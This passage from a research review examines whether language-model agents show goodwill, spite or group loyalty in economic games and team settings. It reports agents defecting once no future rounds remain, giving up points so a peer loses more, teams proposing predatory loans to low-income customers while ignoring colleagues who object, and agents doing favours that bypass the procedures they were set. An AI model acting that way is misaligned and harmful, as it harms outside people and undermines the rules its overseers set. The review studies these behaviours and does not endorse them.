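The cooperation broke down as the game neared its end. In the ninth round, one agent raised its output to 4.5, which corresponds to a weight of 0.6. In the last round, an agent made the most profitable selfish choice, and its weight returned to zero. Sobel would call this cooperation instrumental reciprocity, because the apparent goodwill disappeared when there were no later rounds to protect.

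The estimated weights can mislead even before the last round. The agent that cut output first produced 3.75 in the third, fourth and fifth rounds, but its estimated weight rose from 0.5 to 0.875 and then to 1, because its rival was cutting output and the formula divides by the rival's output. An agent that had simply decided to produce 3.75 would have appeared to care more about its rival each round.

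The prompts also explain some of the agents' behaviour. When prompts told agents to maximise their profit in the current round only, they settled on the selfish outcome. In a companion game where agents bid for a shared resource, the cooperative prompt explained that everyone would gain from lower bids. It also gave agents good advice on how to achieve this, which was to signal their willingness to cooperate, match a cooperative opponent and punish one that exploited them.

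### Compromise between partners

*Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (Okada, Garg and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which partners really did share their payoffs. Copies of Meta's Llama 3.3 chose how far to go into dangerous territory, on a scale from 1 to 9. Going further brought more food but a higher risk of meeting a predator. The agents played first alone and then in pairs. Each pair went to the midpoint of the partners' two choices, and the partners shared all gains and losses equally. The researchers compared 800 agents with 764 people who had done the same task.

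In pairs, cautious agents became bolder and bold agents became more cautious, as people did. Okada and colleagues estimated that agents gave their partner's outcome an average weight of 0.21, compared with 0.34 for people. For 42% of the agents, the weight was zero or negative.

These weights are hard to interpret as goodwill. The partners always received the same amount, so caring about each other should not have changed their choices. The weights may instead reflect how far an agent accommodated its partner's attitude to risk. For example, a bold agent might take fewer risks because its partner disliked them, which would be a kind of consideration.

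But the agents' movements don't look much like consideration for their partners. People tended to move towards a partner who had moved towards them in the previous round. The agents did not detectably do this, and they compromised more readily when it raised their rewards. Cautious agents, who could earn more by going further, also moved more than bold ones, whereas among people the bold partner moved more. All the agents were copies of one model, and they made no choices about their partners after the sharing ended.

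### Taking less so that a peer gets less

Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues (2025), in *neuralFOMO*, looked for envy in eight models from 2025. A model chose among four ways to give points to itself and a peer. It could change its choice after learning whether it was ahead or behind, and again after learning what the peer had chosen. One set of options was:

| Option | Model gets | Peer gets |
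|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 7 |
| B | 4 | 2 |
| C | 1 | −1 |
| D | −3 | −5 |

In one exchange, Qwen3 first chose A, then switched to C after the peer made an aggressive choice. It gave up 4 points to make the peer lose 8, which would require a regard weight below −1/2. Llama 4 Maverick was the most consistently hostile, and in another set of options it accepted losses to impose larger ones on the peer.

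Some of the choices that Ramamoorthy and colleagues describe as cooperative or ethical are not generous either. Mistral Small reliably chose B, and its explanation was that it was being fair. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also chose B every time, and its explanation was that both models would gain. But B gives the chooser 1 point less than A and gives the peer 5 points less. Someone with a fixed regard weight would choose B only if the weight were below −1/5. Someone who minded being behind much more than being ahead would also choose it. The researchers say the gap between the two scores is the same for every option in this set, but the peer is 2 points ahead under A and 2 points behind under the others.

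The models' behaviour need not come from envy. The prompt described an evaluation and told the model whether it was leading or lagging, so a model that took this to be a contest had a selfish reason to hold the peer back. Gioia's raffle separated rivalry from a dislike of having less. It would be useful to make a similar comparison here by giving the models the same choices and scores without a contest.

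### A common goal and the people outside it

If working towards a common goal made agents more caring in general, teams should treat outsiders at least as well as single agents do. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), mostly at Anthropic, provide some evidence in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*. They gave single agents and teams twelve business tasks in which the client could gain at other people's expense, and scored the results for business value and ethics. On the ten consulting tasks, the ethics score measured how well a proposal fitted the published principles that Anthropic uses to train its Claude models.

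On average, teams of Claude Opus 4.1 agents scored higher on business value and lower on ethics than single agents. In one task, a bank wanted more profit from consumer loans. Shen and colleagues report that a single agent refused to target the most profitable customers, saying this would be predatory lending, and proposed a financial health programme instead. A team proposed finding customers in low-income areas and giving them loans that refinanced automatically. Human raters who did not know which proposals came from teams also rated the teams' proposals less ethical, at 0.38 on average against 0.72 for single agents. Single agents refused more often, but this explained only about a fifth of the gap.

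A manager divided the work among the agents, and those with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, often didn't consider who might be hurt. They didn't seem to have turned against outsiders. Some agents objected, but their colleagues ignored their emails and then stopped including them. So the common goal didn't make the agents care much about teammates who objected, either.

However, the single agents had the same business goal, so the comparison shows the effect of dividing work among several agents, not the effect of sharing a goal. The effect also depends on the model. With Claude Opus 4.5, the ethics gap shrank from 0.48 to about 0.05 on the consulting tasks but did not shrink on a news recommendation task. OpenAI's models showed no consistent gap.

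### Preference, imitation or obedience

In each of these experiments, a model's choice could express a preference, imitate what people write, or follow the prompt. To tell a person's preference from a polite answer, researchers rely on choices that require the person to give something up. It is less clear what a language model gives up when it makes a choice. The points in Chen's experiment were numbers in a prompt, and keeping them did not change the model's training or what happened to it afterwards. A model that keeps points may only be predicting what a character who wanted points would do.

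Stated attitudes are no better a guide. Chen told some agents that another group was persecuting theirs and that they could join a neutral third group. None of the GPT-4.1 agents said they would leave, but when leaving meant giving up 3 of their 10 points, all of them chose to leave. In one of Ramamoorthy and colleagues' questionnaires, Gemini 2.0 Flash called it infuriating that another model was more intelligent, but in another, about siblings, it gave the most modest answers of the eight models.

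The evidence doesn't fit well with the idea that language models simply imitate human behaviour. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) compared twelve models with results from experiments on people. None of the models gave the usual human amount in dictator games. In prisoner's dilemmas, every model either cooperated far more than people do or didn't cooperate at all. People's contributions to a public good tend to fall over time, but only one of eleven models showed a decline.

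Models could still be imitating what people write about how one ought to behave, which is more generous than how people actually behave. Chen argues that agents repeating the theory of minimal groups would not have favoured outsiders after watching their own group favour them. This rules out imitation of that theory, but people have also written a great deal about conformity, and a model trained on that writing might well copy its group.

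Prompts can produce behaviour that looks like a stable preference. Okada and colleagues gave each agent a few sentences describing its attitude to risk. When playing alone, agents described as cautious chose an average position of 3.1 out of 9, while those described as bold averaged 7.2. Their choices were consistent enough to fit a utility function.

How agents treat each other also depends on the setting. Agents in *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) did each other favours that bypassed the procedure they were supposed to follow. When the researchers removed a channel where everyone could see all the messages, the rate of favours fell from 86% to 20%, and agents stopped volunteering help. An agent can't volunteer to meet a need it doesn't know about, so this doesn't show that the agents had been unkind all along. After Yadav and colleagues introduced their bonus for sharing, some models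 began sending information that nobody had requested.

People also get their loyalties from what they hear and read, and we still call them preferences, so it seems fair to do the same for agents. But a preference should survive a change in the wording or in the other agents present. By that standard, the best candidate among these results is Claude Opus 5.5's reluctance to favour its own group. Chen's prompts didn't ask for it, and it largely held even when the agent saw everyone else favouring their own. However, it is a preference for treating groups alike, not goodwill that came from sharing an outcome.

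A limited search of preprints found no experiment that randomly assigned language models to team pay or rival pay, ended the arrangement, and then measured how much they gave to one another. Chen's societies could be used for this with only a small change. The experimenter could tell some groups that their members will share all their points equally, and others that each agent keeps its own. In a sharing group of four, an agent gets a quarter of a point whether it keeps a point or gives it to a teammate. A selfish agent would have no reason to prefer either until the sharing ended, and would then keep everything.

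The experimenter would also have to show every group the same scripted log. Agents that share their points would probably be more generous to their teammates. Since these models tend to copy behaviour they have seen, copying alone could keep them giving after the sharing ended.
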